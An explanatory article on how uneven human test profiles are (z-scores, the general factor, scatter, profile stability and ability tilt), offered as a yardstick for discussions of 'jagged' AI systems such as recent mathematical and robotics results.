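# Uneven Abilities in People and Animals as a Comparison for Jagged AI

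## What does it mean to call a mind's abilities uneven?

An individual's abilities are uneven when that individual does much better at some tasks than at others. Psychologists have measured such differences in people for more than a century, and biologists study similar ones between species. Some AI systems excel at work few people can do but fail at work most people find easy, and writers on AI call these systems jagged. People compare these systems with humans and animals both to excuse their unevenness and to condemn it.

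Two results from late 2026 show the pattern. On December 2 the AI company Anthropic released a five-page paper, under the name of its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every such rule maps at least one line through the origin into itself. That line is an invariant subspace, and mathematicians use such subspaces to break a complicated rule into simpler ones. The open question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting that matters most for mathematical physics, has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema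 del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes partial results in 1954 and 1973, counterexamples in a broader class of spaces in the 1980s, and a 2013 proof by two specialists, who withdrew it when a gap came to light within days. On November 14 an internal Claude model found that the answer is no, and the paper constructs an operator with only the trivial invariant subspaces. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself ran the formal proof through three separate proof checkers and confirmed that it addresses the Hilbert-space problem, not an easier version.

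The other result comes from *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which tested language models on housework and light factory work. The models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

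The proof and the robot scores come from different models, so together they don't describe a single system's abilities, though the robot results are uneven on their own. The laundry result is also hard to interpret, because a person who had to control 29 joints by writing code might fail too, and it is not obvious which human performance is the fair comparison.

The use of "jagged" to describe AI dates from September 2023, when the management scholar Ethan Mollick and his co-authors released a Harvard Business School working paper on AI and the productivity of knowledge workers. The paper was published in a journal in March 2026, according to D3 at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick explains that they needed a term for AI's tendency to do some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that did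 not match human intuitions about difficulty. They wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem similarly difficult but that it does badly. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to a mailing list on word histories, judged that the 2023 paper probably inspired him. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, likewise credits Mollick's study with the word and Karpathy with helping to spread it. The change of noun matters a little, because a frontier between tasks looks jagged only to someone with expectations about how hard the tasks are, whereas "jagged intelligence" sounds like a property of the system alone.

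One common reaction to jagged AI is that people are like this too. The blog post *we are all spiky* (2025) points out that people match faces brilliantly but have no feel for exponential growth, and finds it odd that anyone expected AI to be different. The opposite reaction is that AI is alien because its skills are not linked the way human skills are. Karpathy's 2024 post, *Jagged Intelligence*, contrasts AI with people, in whom many kinds of knowledge and problem solving are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) goes further and compares building AI to summoning ghosts rather than growing animals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people, but not in AI.

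The two reactions sound like contradictories. Whether they are depends on what "uneven" means, and for that some statistics are necessary.

### Profiles and norm groups

Suppose an adult named Ana takes five tests. She defines 52 words correctly, solves 17 arithmetic problems, completes 27 pattern puzzles, recalls 32 details of a story and copies 55 symbols in two minutes. Her highest number is for copying symbols, but we can't tell from this whether she is good at it, because the tests count different things. To compare her scores, a psychologist needs to know how other people do on the same tests.

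Those other people are the norm group, the population against which a score counts as high or low. For each test the psychologist takes the group's average, μ, and its standard deviation (SD), σ. The SD measures spread: it is the square root of the average squared distance from the group's average. Ana's raw score x then becomes a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of +1 means one standard deviation above the group's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the group do better than +1, and about 2% do better than +2. With made-up norms, Ana's results look like this.

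| Test | Ana's raw score | Norm group's average | Norm group's SD | Ana's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 52 | 40 | 10 | +1.2 |
| Arithmetic | 17 | 15 | 5 | +0.4 |
| Pattern puzzles | 27 | 30 | 10 | −0.3 |
| Story recall | 32 | 25 | 10 | +0.7 |
| Symbol copying | 55 | 70 | 15 | −1.0 |

Symbol copying is her weakest test, even though it has her largest raw number. The last column is her profile, which means one individual's scores across several abilities on a common scale. Real intelligence tests work the same way but have more tasks, which psychologists call subtests, and combine two or more subtests into an index score.

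A profile has a level, a scatter and a shape. Ana's level is the average of her five z-scores, +0.2, so she is slightly above the norm group overall. Her scatter is the spread of the scores around that average. It can be the distance from best to worst, which is 2.2, or the SD of the five scores, which is about 0.77. Her shape is the pattern of high and low scores. She is good with words and slow with symbols.

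Level, scatter and shape can vary separately. Someone who beat Ana by exactly one SD on every test would have a higher level but the same scatter and shape. Someone with z-scores of −0.8, 0.0, +0.7, −0.3 and +1.4 would match her level and scatter but have the opposite shape. So people who call abilities "uneven" may be complaining about scatter (the gaps are too large) or shape (the gaps are in strange places), and writers on AI often don't distinguish the two.

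All of this depends on the norm group. Suppose the psychologist compares Ana's vocabulary with that of professional editors, who average 58 words with an SD of 6. Her z-score drops from +1.2 to −1.0, so vocabulary goes from being her greatest strength to tying for her greatest weakness, even though she knows the same words as before.

The same hazard arises with AI. To illustrate their method in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind calculated human-based z-scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. The model scored 1.99 SDs above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 SDs below it on a set of visual puzzles. But the mathematics score was relative to experts, while the puzzle score was relative to people more generally. Against ordinary adults, the mathematics score would have been higher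 and the gap wider.

### Correlation and the general factor

The claim that human skills "hang together" is about correlation. A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group of people. It is calculated by multiplying each person's z-scores on the two tests and averaging the products over everyone. If people who are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other, most products are positive and so is r. Its maximum is 1, and it is 0 when neither score helps predict the other. When r is 0.5, the best straight-line guess for someone with a z-score of +2 on one test is a z-score of +1 on the other.

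On mental tests the correlations are nearly always positive. People who know many words tend, on the whole, to do better than average at arithmetic, at pattern puzzles and at remembering stories. Psychologists call this finding the positive manifold. Charles Spearman described it in 1904 and proposed a way to summarize it, the general factor, or g. In the simplest version, the score of person i on test j has two parts:

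z_ij = λ_j × g_i + s_ij

Here g_i is the person's z-score on the general factor. The loading λ_j measures how closely test j follows that factor, and s_ij is everything else, including abilities particular to that test and luck. If these leftover parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48.

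A person's abilities can be quite uneven even under a positive manifold, where scores on all tests correlate positively. If a test has a loading of 0.7 on g, then g accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the differences between people on that test. Among people one SD above average in g, the average score on the test is +0.7 SDs, but about a third of them score either below roughly 0 or above roughly +1.4. In a long battery where every pair of tests correlates at r, people's scores have an average variance (the square of the SD) of 1 − r around their own personal averages. At r = 0, where the abilities are unrelated, the scatter is about one SD. At r = 0.5 it is still about 0.7 SDs, and at r = 1 every profile is flat. This arithmetic shows only that such unevenness is possible, and how much scatter healthy people show on real tests has to be measured.

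g summarizes how people differ, so it can only be defined for a population. The statistics don't show that it is a mechanism in the head that powers performance on every test. In a population of exact copies of Ana, all with identical scores, there would be no correlations and no g, though every copy would have the same working mind as Ana. A general factor also doesn't require a single cause. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold like the one Spearman had found also appears if each test draws on a large random sample of small, independent abilities, because any two samples will overlap. None of this makes g unreal or useless, since a price index is also a summary and is both real and useful.

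A single AI system can have scatter among its abilities, but a correlation between abilities can only be computed across many systems, which weakens the usual form of the "alien" reaction. Karpathy's remark about birth to adulthood raises a separate problem. Children improve at nearly everything as they grow, so most skills rise together across childhood, as do vocabulary and shoe size. That doesn't show that a twelve-year-old who is ahead of other twelve-year-olds in one subject will be ahead in another.

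### Three kinds of unevenness

Much of the disagreement about jagged AI comes from using one word for three different comparisons.

One kind of unevenness is between the abilities of a single person, with other people as the norm group. Examples are Ana's gap between vocabulary and symbol copying, and the gap in a student who is far ahead in mathematics and behind in reading. Research on g and on correlations between abilities concerns this kind of unevenness.

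Another comparison is between what a species can do and what humans can do. A homing pigeon can find its way back to its loft over hundreds of kilometers but can't read a map. It may still be average in every ability by pigeon standards, and its abilities look uneven only when measured against human ones. The contrast between the invariant subspace problem and the laundry likewise measures an AI system against humans.

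The remaining comparison is between near-identical problems within one ability. Mitchell's essay gives an example from researchers at Apple. In the problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included distractions like this. Those models are now old, so the result is no guide to how the models of late 2026 would do on such problems. But this kind of failure is distinct, and an ordinary profile hides it. Two test-takers can each get 80% on an arithmetic test, one by missing only the hardest fifth of the problems and the other by missing a fifth with no discernible pattern. Their scores are equal, but a teacher could use only the first to predict which problems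 the test-taker will get right tomorrow.

The two reactions can both be partly right because they often answer different questions. When The Yale Review essay says that human skills predict similar skills, its evidence about AI is mostly of the kiwi sort, so replying that some people are good at words and bad at numbers does not rebut it. The "spiky" blog post also makes a mistake. Most people match faces well and misjudge exponential growth, so these strengths and weaknesses describe the species and do not make any one person's profile uneven by human norms.

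When people are the norm group, the typical human profile is flat by construction. Most adults recognize a friend's face at a glance and cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but the average adult's z-score is zero on both tasks because the formula subtracts the average. The profile therefore doesn't show strengths and weaknesses common to the whole species. If current AI systems were the norm group, an ordinary adult would score far below average in advanced mathematics and far above average at using a washing machine.

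Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept", and they use an aggregate of people as the baseline because individual people are jagged too. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern counts as smooth, whatever its level, and their jaggedness index is the scatter of a model's z-scores. They have a practical reason for using a human baseline, since many worries about safety and usability come from the differences between what a model can do and what people can do. But a baseline made by averaging people is smoother than nearly any of the people in it. Finding that an AI system has more scatter than the average human profile therefore shows very little, because individual people such as Ana do too. The informative comparison is with the scatter of individual people on the same tests.

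## How uneven is an ordinary person's test profile?

A healthy adult who takes a long series of mental tests usually has a gap of about three standard deviations (SDs) between their best and worst scores. Schretlen, Munro and colleagues (2003) measured this gap in *Examining the range of normal intraindividual variability in neuropsychological test performance*. They used data from a study of normal aging, excluding 54 people with significant health problems and keeping 197 adults aged 20 to 92. Each person completed 15 tests, which produced 32 scores. The researchers converted these to z-scores and subtracted each person's lowest from their highest. The gap averaged 3.4 SDs and ranged from 1.6 to 6.1. It exceeded 3 SDs in 66% of people.

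Someone with a gap of 3.4 SDs between their highest and lowest scores might do better than about 95% of people on one test and worse than about 95% on another. A single mishap, such as a misheard instruction, could produce a gap like this, so Schretlen and colleagues dropped everyone's highest and lowest scores and recalculated the gaps. Even then, 27% of people had a gap above 3 SDs. Gaps were somewhat larger in older people and in people who performed worse overall.

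The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), a widely used intelligence test, has far fewer scores but shows similar unevenness. Each subtest has an average score of 10 and an SD of 3. In the samples used to set the test's norms, 86–87% of adults had a gap of at least 5 points (1.7 SDs) between their best and worst subtests, and about 18% had a gap of at least 9 points (3 SDs). Joseph Matarazzo and colleagues drew attention to this scatter in the late 1980s, when they analyzed the norm sample for the version then in use. Test publishers choose these samples to represent the general population, so unusual volunteers can't explain the result.

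A person's scores can vary widely even when all the tests measure one family of abilities. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* (Buczylowska and Petermann, 2018) examined executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their own behavior, in 444 German adults. The participants did six tasks, including solving mazes, putting errands in a workable order and listing words beginning with a given letter. After adjustment for age, 58% had a gap of more than 2 SDs between their best and worst tasks, and only 4% had a gap of 1 SD or less.

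### Why g leaves room for large gaps

A positive manifold leaves room for uneven profiles, and the equation for the general factor shows how large the gaps should be. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pair of tests in a battery correlates at the same value, r. Then every test has a loading of √r, and the score of person i on test j is

z_ij = √r × g_i + √(1 − r) × e_ij

Here e_ij is the leftover part of the score, rescaled so that its SD is 1. The g_i term is the same for every test a person takes, so it raises or lowers the whole profile and cancels when we subtract the worst score from the best. Only the e_ij term produces scatter, and its SD is √(1 − r).

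g evens out a person's test profile less than you might expect, because the within-person spread is √(1 − r) SDs, where r is the average correlation between tests. At r = 0.45, a plausible average for an intelligence test, the spread is √0.55, or about 0.74 SDs, which is only a quarter less than if the tests were uncorrelated. Halving the spread would require an average correlation of 0.75.

The gap between a person's best and worst scores also tends to grow with the number of tests, because a new test can widen the gap but never shrink it. For ten independent draws from a bell curve, the expected distance between the largest and the smallest is 3.08 SDs. For ten tests that correlate at 0.45, the expected gap is 3.08 × 0.74, or about 2.3 SDs. That is 34 points on an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points. The table shows the same illustrative calculation for other numbers of tests.

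| Number of tests | Expected gap if tests are unrelated (SDs) | Expected gap at r = 0.45 (SDs) | The same gap in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.73 | 26 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.28 | 34 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 2.77 | 42 |
| 32 | 4.14 | 3.07 | 46 |

Ana's gap of 2.2 SDs on five tests is a little larger than you would expect from the table, but well within the ordinary range.

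The formula does fairly well even though real tests don't all correlate equally and their scores don't follow perfect bell curves. The six executive tasks correlated at 0.25 on average, which implies an expected gap of about 2.2 SDs. Buczylowska and Petermann found average gaps of 1.8 to 2.2 SDs in four age groups. For Schretlen's 32 scores, the formula gives an average gap of 3.4 SDs when the average correlation is about one third.

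A study of aging provides a better check, because the strength of g changed while the people and the tests stayed the same. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* (Moodie, Corley and colleagues, 2025) followed 418 people born in 1936, who took 13 tests on five occasions between the ages of about 70 and 82. Over those years, g's share of the differences between people rose from 25% to 36%. By the formula, the within-person spread should have fallen from about 0.87 to 0.80 SDs, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.75. The formula gets the size of the drop right, but its predictions are slightly too high, probably because some of the tests, such as two that involve pronouncing words, have more in common than g captures.

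### Rare for one pair, common in a battery

Suppose a psychologist decides in advance to compare a client's vocabulary and arithmetic scores. If the two tests correlate at 0.45, only about 6% of people have a difference of 2 SDs or more in either direction, so a difference that large is unusual for that pair. But a battery of ten tests contains 45 possible pairs. If every pair correlates at 0.45, about two thirds of people have a difference of at least 2 SDs in at least one pair. A psychologist who gives all ten tests, picks out the largest difference and then looks up how rare it is for that pair will find something "abnormal" in most healthy clients.

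In *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population*, Carroll, Odland and colleagues (2011) estimated how often healthy people have large gaps between their scores on the fourth edition of the Wechsler test. They used the correlations between its scales in the norm sample to simulate healthy people's profiles. In the simulation, 49% of people had at least one 15-point difference between two index scores, and 16% had a difference of 25 points or more. A 15-point difference looks uncommon in the published tables, which treat one comparison at a time. The simulation also found that 78% of people had at least one subtest score three points below their own subtest average.

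The same logic applies to low scores, which psychologists often care about more than gaps. A multivariate base rate is the share of healthy people who have at least a given number of low scores across a battery of tests. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* (Cook, Iverson and Karr, 2025) gives such rates for 1,269 people aged 7 to 17 who took a short tablet-based battery from the US National Institutes of Health and had no known condition likely to affect their thinking. On five tests of memory, speed and mental control, 45% had at least one score at or below the 16th percentile, about one SD below average, and 17% had two or more. About 16% had at least one score at or below the 5th percentile.

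That last figure reflects the positive manifold. If the five tests were unrelated, about 23% of people would have at least one score in the bottom 5%. If the tests correlated perfectly, the figure would be 5%, because the same people would be at the bottom on every test. The true figure is between the two, and not especially close to 5%.

The rates also varied with the children's verbal scores (vocabulary and word reading). Among those with below-average verbal scores, 29% had at least one other score at or below the 5th percentile, compared with 9% of those with above-average verbal scores. The first group didn't necessarily have more scatter, because someone whose scores are lower overall needs only a small dip to fall below a fixed cutoff.

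### Scatter mistaken for damage

Misreading normal scatter in test scores can do harm. A neuropsychologist who examines someone after a head injury seldom has earlier test scores and must estimate the patient's original abilities. One traditional approach, which Muriel Lezak's textbook *Neuropsychological Assessment* calls the best performance method, uses the patient's highest scores to estimate the original level and treats much lower scores as signs of loss.

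Treating a person's best score as their true level can make a healthy person seem to have declined. In the illustrative battery of ten tests, a person's best result is on average 1.1 SDs, or 17 IQ points, above their own average, so a clinician who used it this way would see a decline on nearly every other test. Fixed cutoffs can also make healthy people look impaired. Heyanka, Holster and Golden (2013), in *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability in healthy individuals with high average intelligence*, tested 46 well-educated adults on a long battery. All of them had a gap of at least 1 SD, and 59% had at least one score that would count as impaired under a lenient cutoff of 1 to 1.5 SDs below average.

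Schretlen and colleagues concluded that clinicians should base a diagnosis on a recognizable pattern and not on variability alone. Several weak scores that all involve memory, for instance, mean more than one weak score of any kind. Carroll and colleagues recommend that clinicians choose their comparisons beforehand, which leaves fewer chances to find a large gap by luck. A more recent approach is to build norms for scatter itself. *Developing and validating normed scores for cognitive dispersion among older adults* describes norms from 4,283 older people without cognitive impairment. Clinicians can use them to check whether a patient's profile is more uneven than those of similar healthy people, which is a sensible comparison because some clinical groups have more scatter on average.

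### Are abler people more uneven?

Charles Spearman found that test scores correlated more weakly among typical children than among children with special educational needs. He thought that g mattered less at higher levels of ability, an idea psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. It suggests that high scorers are more specialized, with one person strong in numbers and another in words.

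A fair amount of evidence supports the idea that scores on different tests are less closely related among people of higher ability. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites data on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, whom researchers had divided by their scores on a verbal reasoning test. One common component accounted for 43.6% of the variation on seven other tests among the low scorers but 36.2% among the high scorers. Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, analyzed German norm samples for the Wechsler tests, with 4,129 people in all, and found that the general factor, g, weakened with rising ability at every age. The effect was largest in young adults. A meta-analysis of 42,207 German children and adolescents, *General Intelligence Contributions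 to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, found a small effect in the same direction. A test with a g loading of 0.70 at average ability would have a loading of about 0.65 one standard deviation higher.

Other results are weaker. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, studied British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The tests had more in common in the lower-scoring half at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, used simulated data to show that the pattern could arise without any real difference in how closely abilities are related. A child who is ill, unmotivated or confused by the language of the test may do badly on everything. If there were enough such children among the low scorers, the tests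 would correlate more strongly in that group.

Weaker correlations between tests in a group also don't necessarily mean bigger gaps within its members' profiles. A population of exact copies of Ana, for instance, would have no correlations between tests, yet every profile would be as uneven as hers. High scorers might therefore have a weaker g without more scatter, so it is better to measure scatter directly.

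Studies that directly measured whether scatter rises with ability have found conflicting results. Schretlen and colleagues found more scatter in people with lower overall performance, whereas Buczylowska and Petermann found slightly more in people with higher ability (r = 0.10). In the Scottish data, profiles became flatter as average scores fell, but everyone was also getting older, so the effect of ability is hard to separate from that of age. *Tilt Increases at Higher Ability Levels* (Coyle, Minnigh and colleagues, 2025) examined ability tilt, the difference between a person's scores on two abilities, on the SAT and ACT college admission tests. Tilts toward mathematics and toward verbal ability both grew with g. This fits Spearman's idea, though the difference between two school-related abilities is a narrow measure of a whole profile.

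*Heterogeneous Ability Profiles May Be a Unique Indicator of Impending Cognitive Decline* (Salthouse and Soubelet, 2014), the largest of the direct studies, measured memory, speed, reasoning and spatial ability in 4,775 adults, averaging three tests for each ability. A person's average level and age together accounted for only about 1% of the differences in scatter across the four abilities. Scatter still varied a great deal between people. For example, two people in their forties had nearly the same average, but the SD across their abilities was 0.21 for one and 0.94 for the other.

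Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Salthouse and Soubelet point out that scatter tends to shrink near the top and bottom of a test's range. If a battery is too easy, able people score near the maximum on everything and their profiles look flat. The same happens near the minimum for people who struggle with a battery that is too hard. *Cognitive Growth and Dispersion at Midlife* (Reynolds, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the link between ability and scatter depended on the battery used. In 1,245 adults, aged about 33 on average, scatter had a correlation of 0.37 with overall performance on the third edition of the Wechsler test, meaning that abler people tended to have more uneven profiles. On the other battery the correlation was 0.07.

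## Is the shape of a profile stable, and does it predict anything?

The level of a person's test profile changes little over a few years, but its shape changes a great deal. In one outpatient clinic, 225 children and adolescents took the fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) twice, on average 2.6 years apart. Their overall IQ scores on the two tests correlated above 0.80. The differences within each child's profile were much less stable. Differences between composite scores had an average correlation of 0.36, and differences between subtests only 0.26, so a child's best subtest the first time was a poor guide to the best one the second time.

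Unusual scatter rarely recurred either. Agreement between the two occasions ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Other research also finds that level is stable. *Long-Term Stability of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children-Third Edition* (Canivez and Watkins, 1998) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the overall IQ scores of 667 students whom schools had evaluated twice for special education, almost three years apart. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit and colleagues, 2024) quotes a description of cognitive ability as "the most stable psychological trait". All the children in the clinic and school samples had come to professional attention, and some of the clinic's patients may have changed more than most children do. But there is a simple statistical reason to expect the same contrast in anyone.

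### Why differences are less stable than scores

Suppose that every pair of tests in a battery correlates at r = 0.45, as in the earlier illustrations, and that each test correlates with itself at s = 0.66 a few years later, which was the clinic's average for subtests. Suppose also that two different tests correlate as strongly across the years as they do on the same day. Then the distance between a child's score on one test and that child's own average has a stability of

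(s − r) / (1 − r) = (0.66 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.38

The child's average over ten such tests has a stability of

(s + 9r) / (1 + 9r) = 4.71 / 5.05 ≈ 0.93

These are the same ten tests taken by the same children. Averaging lets good and bad luck on the separate tests cancel out, so the level is more stable than any one score. Subtracting removes g, which is lasting and shared by all the tests, but keeps the luck. The clinic's figure for subtests was even lower than 0.38, but the formula gives 0.26 if the tests correlate at 0.54 instead of 0.45.

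If score differences correlate at 0.26 over 2.6 years, only about a quarter of their variance lasts that long. In healthy people, the expected gap of 2.3 SDs between the best and worst of ten tests would then shrink to a lasting gap of roughly 1.2 SDs. This is a crude estimate from a clinical sample, and adults' profiles are probably steadier than children's, but much of the scatter on any one day is still not a lasting feature of the person.

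### What a low score is made of

Even a difference that does last may not reflect the ability that the test's label suggests. The WISC-V has ten main subtests, and each pair of them forms an index that is supposed to measure one of five broad abilities: verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and processing speed. Psychologists often report a strength or weakness when an index is well above or below the child's overall score. To find out what such differences reflect, de Jong (2023), in *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses*, divided each subtest score into four unrelated parts:

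z = √G × g + √B × b + √S × s + √E × e

In this equation, g is the general factor, b is what remains of the broad ability once g is removed, s is an ability specific to that subtest, and e is measurement error. Each has an SD of 1. The capital letters are the shares of the subtest's variance from each part, and they add up to 1. The table gives these shares for one subtest from each index in the Dutch version of the test.

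| Subtest | What the child does | g | Broad ability | Task-specific ability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Defines words | 33% | 24% | 30% | 12% |
| Block Design | Copies patterns with blocks | 47% | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Matrix Reasoning | Completes visual patterns | 41% | 4% | 39% | 16% |
| Digit Span | Repeats strings of digits | 37% | 17% | 32% | 15% |
| Symbol Search | Looks for symbols at speed | 22% | 39% | 25% | 14% |
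| Average of all ten | | 36% | 19% | 31% | 15% |

On average, the broad ability accounts for about a fifth of a subtest's variance, less than the task-specific ability does. The American version has similar proportions.

De Jong then simulated a million children. Each had random values for 26 independent components (g, five broad abilities, ten task-specific abilities and ten errors), which the formula turned into subtest scores. Because the simulated children's underlying abilities were known exactly, De Jong could check whether an apparent weakness was real. De Jong counted a weakness wherever an index fell below the child's overall score by the margin the test manual treats as statistically significant, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 SDs, and then looked for a weakness of the same size in the corresponding broad ability.

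An observed strength or weakness matched one in the underlying broad ability in only 40–74% of cases. The match rate was highest for processing speed and lowest for fluid reasoning. Fluid reasoning is almost the same thing as g in this model, so subtracting the overall score leaves hardly any of it to measure, and the index difference mostly reflects the peculiarities of two tasks. About 30% of simulated children with no apparent weakness on an index still had one in the broad ability.

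These figures make profiles look slightly less reliable than they are, because a sharp cutoff counts a child who narrowly misses it as a mismatch. They also depend on the factor model behind the test. Digit Span probably relies more on memory for words and sounds, while its partner, which uses pictures, relies more on visual memory. A child who does badly only on Digit Span may therefore have a real problem that is narrower than "working memory". But a psychologist who sees the low index can't easily tell this from a general memory problem or a bad morning.

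### Tilt and the field of achievement

A measure too noisy to describe one child can still predict average outcomes for thousands of people. The best evidence that profile shape predicts anything comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began identifying talented American students in 1972 and has followed them into middle age. SMPY gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which is meant for students about four years older, so that their scores would not bunch near the maximum.

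In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 SMPY participants more than 25 years after they took the test. They measured each person's level, which was the sum of the mathematics and verbal scores, and ability tilt, which was the mathematics score minus the verbal score. Level predicted how much people achieved, and tilt predicted the field they achieved it in. People whose scores tilted toward mathematics at 13 were more likely to earn science degrees and patents, and those whose scores tilted toward verbal ability were more likely to earn humanities degrees and publish books.

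Mathematics and verbal scores don't measure spatial ability, such as picturing an object from another angle. In the late 1970s, SMPY also gave spatial tests to 563 participants who were in the top 0.5% on the SAT. More than 30 years later, Kell, Lubinski and colleagues compared those who had obtained patents or published research in different fields. They reported in *Creativity and Technical Innovation* (2013) that the two SAT scores accounted for 10.8% of the variance among these outcomes, and spatial ability for another 7.6%.

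Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report in *Intellectual Precocity* that 160 of the 563 had a patent or a relevant publication by age 48. Those who published in the humanities or social sciences had been stronger in verbal than in spatial ability as adolescents, while those with patents had been stronger in spatial than in verbal ability. Those who published in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) tended to have been high on all three abilities. This is an impressive result for tests taken at 13, though they left more than 80% of the variance among the outcomes unexplained. Interests account for some of the rest. Adding a questionnaire about values, also taken at 13, to the SAT improved predictions of participants' college degrees ten years later.

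Similar links appear in the general population, not just among very talented people. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) reviews research with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a large representative sample of young Americans. Mathematics tilt predicted STEM majors and jobs, and verbal tilt predicted majors and jobs in the humanities, with average effects of about 0.35 on a scale much like that of correlations. Among 160,670 college students in another dataset, those whose SAT mathematics scores were high for their level of g got better grades in STEM courses and worse grades in the humanities. Those with high verbal scores for their level of g showed the opposite pattern. These effects averaged about 0.17.

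Coyle explains the pattern with investment theory, the idea that time and effort spent on one ability improve it at the expense of others. A student who spends more time on mathematics, for example, has less time for reading. This is plausible, but the negative effects are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The study of grades calculated the general factor from the SAT scores and grades themselves. Once the study subtracts that general level, a student who is above it in one area must be below it in another, so the calculation itself produces part of the apparent trade-off.

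Investment theory also implies that tilt should grow as teenagers specialize. Coyle (2025), in *Effects of Age and Processing Speed on Tilt are Primarily Linear*, examined one kind of tilt, the gap between technical and academic abilities, in 6,969 people aged 13 to 17. Older teenagers had larger gaps, but the correlation with age was only 0.11, so age accounted for about 1% of the variation in gap size. The study compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone over time.

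### Is tilt anything more than two abilities?

Someone with a strong mathematics tilt is usually good at mathematics, so it is unclear whether tilt predicts a career in engineering because their profile is lopsided or because engineers need mathematics. Kimmo Sorjonen and colleagues argued in 2022 and 2023 that tilt's correlations with such outcomes are spurious, because they follow automatically whenever one of the two abilities correlates more strongly with the outcome than the other. Ganzach, Sorjonen and Pazy put this argument into a few lines of algebra in *What's in a tilt?* (2024).

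Let M and V be a person's mathematics and verbal scores as z-scores, and let Z be the outcome to predict, such as years of education. The tilt model predicts Z from level and tilt, each with its own weight:

Z = β₁(M + V) + β₂(M − V)

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms gives

Z = (β₁ + β₂)M + (β₁ − β₂)V

The second line is an ordinary model with no tilt term, in which mathematics and verbal ability can have different weights. The weights are equal if β₂ is zero, and mathematics counts for more if β₂ is positive. Both models make the same prediction for every person, so no data could support one over the other. A researcher who finds that tilt "matters" has therefore found that the two abilities matter to different degrees.

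Ganzach and colleagues showed this with two NLSY cohorts, born in 1957–64 and 1980–84. They predicted years of education and the logarithm of hourly pay, taking account of age, sex and parents' education. R² is the share of variation in the outcome that the whole model accounts for.

| Cohort and outcome | Weight of level | Weight of tilt | Weight of mathematics | Weight of verbal ability | R², level and tilt | R², separate abilities |
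|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–64, education | 0.274 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.164 | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| 1957–64, pay | 0.205 | 0.057 | 0.263 | 0.148 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1980–84, education | 0.283 | 0.066 | 0.349 | 0.217 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 1980–84, pay | 0.203 | 0.099 | 0.302 | 0.105 | 0.166 | 0.166 |

In every row, apart from rounding, the weight of mathematics equals the weight of level plus the weight of tilt, and the weight of verbal ability equals the weight of level minus the weight of tilt. R² is the same whether the predictors are mathematics and verbal ability or level and tilt.

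Suppose Ben, from the older cohort, has a z-score of +1 in mathematics and 0 in verbal ability. His level is 1 and his tilt is 1, so other things being equal the model predicts that his education is 0.274 + 0.109 = 0.383 SDs above average. If his verbal score were −1 instead, his tilt would double to 2, but his level would drop to 0 and the prediction would fall to 0.218. The model predicts more education for a higher score in either ability, especially mathematics, so the positive weight on tilt does not mean that lopsidedness itself is good for him.

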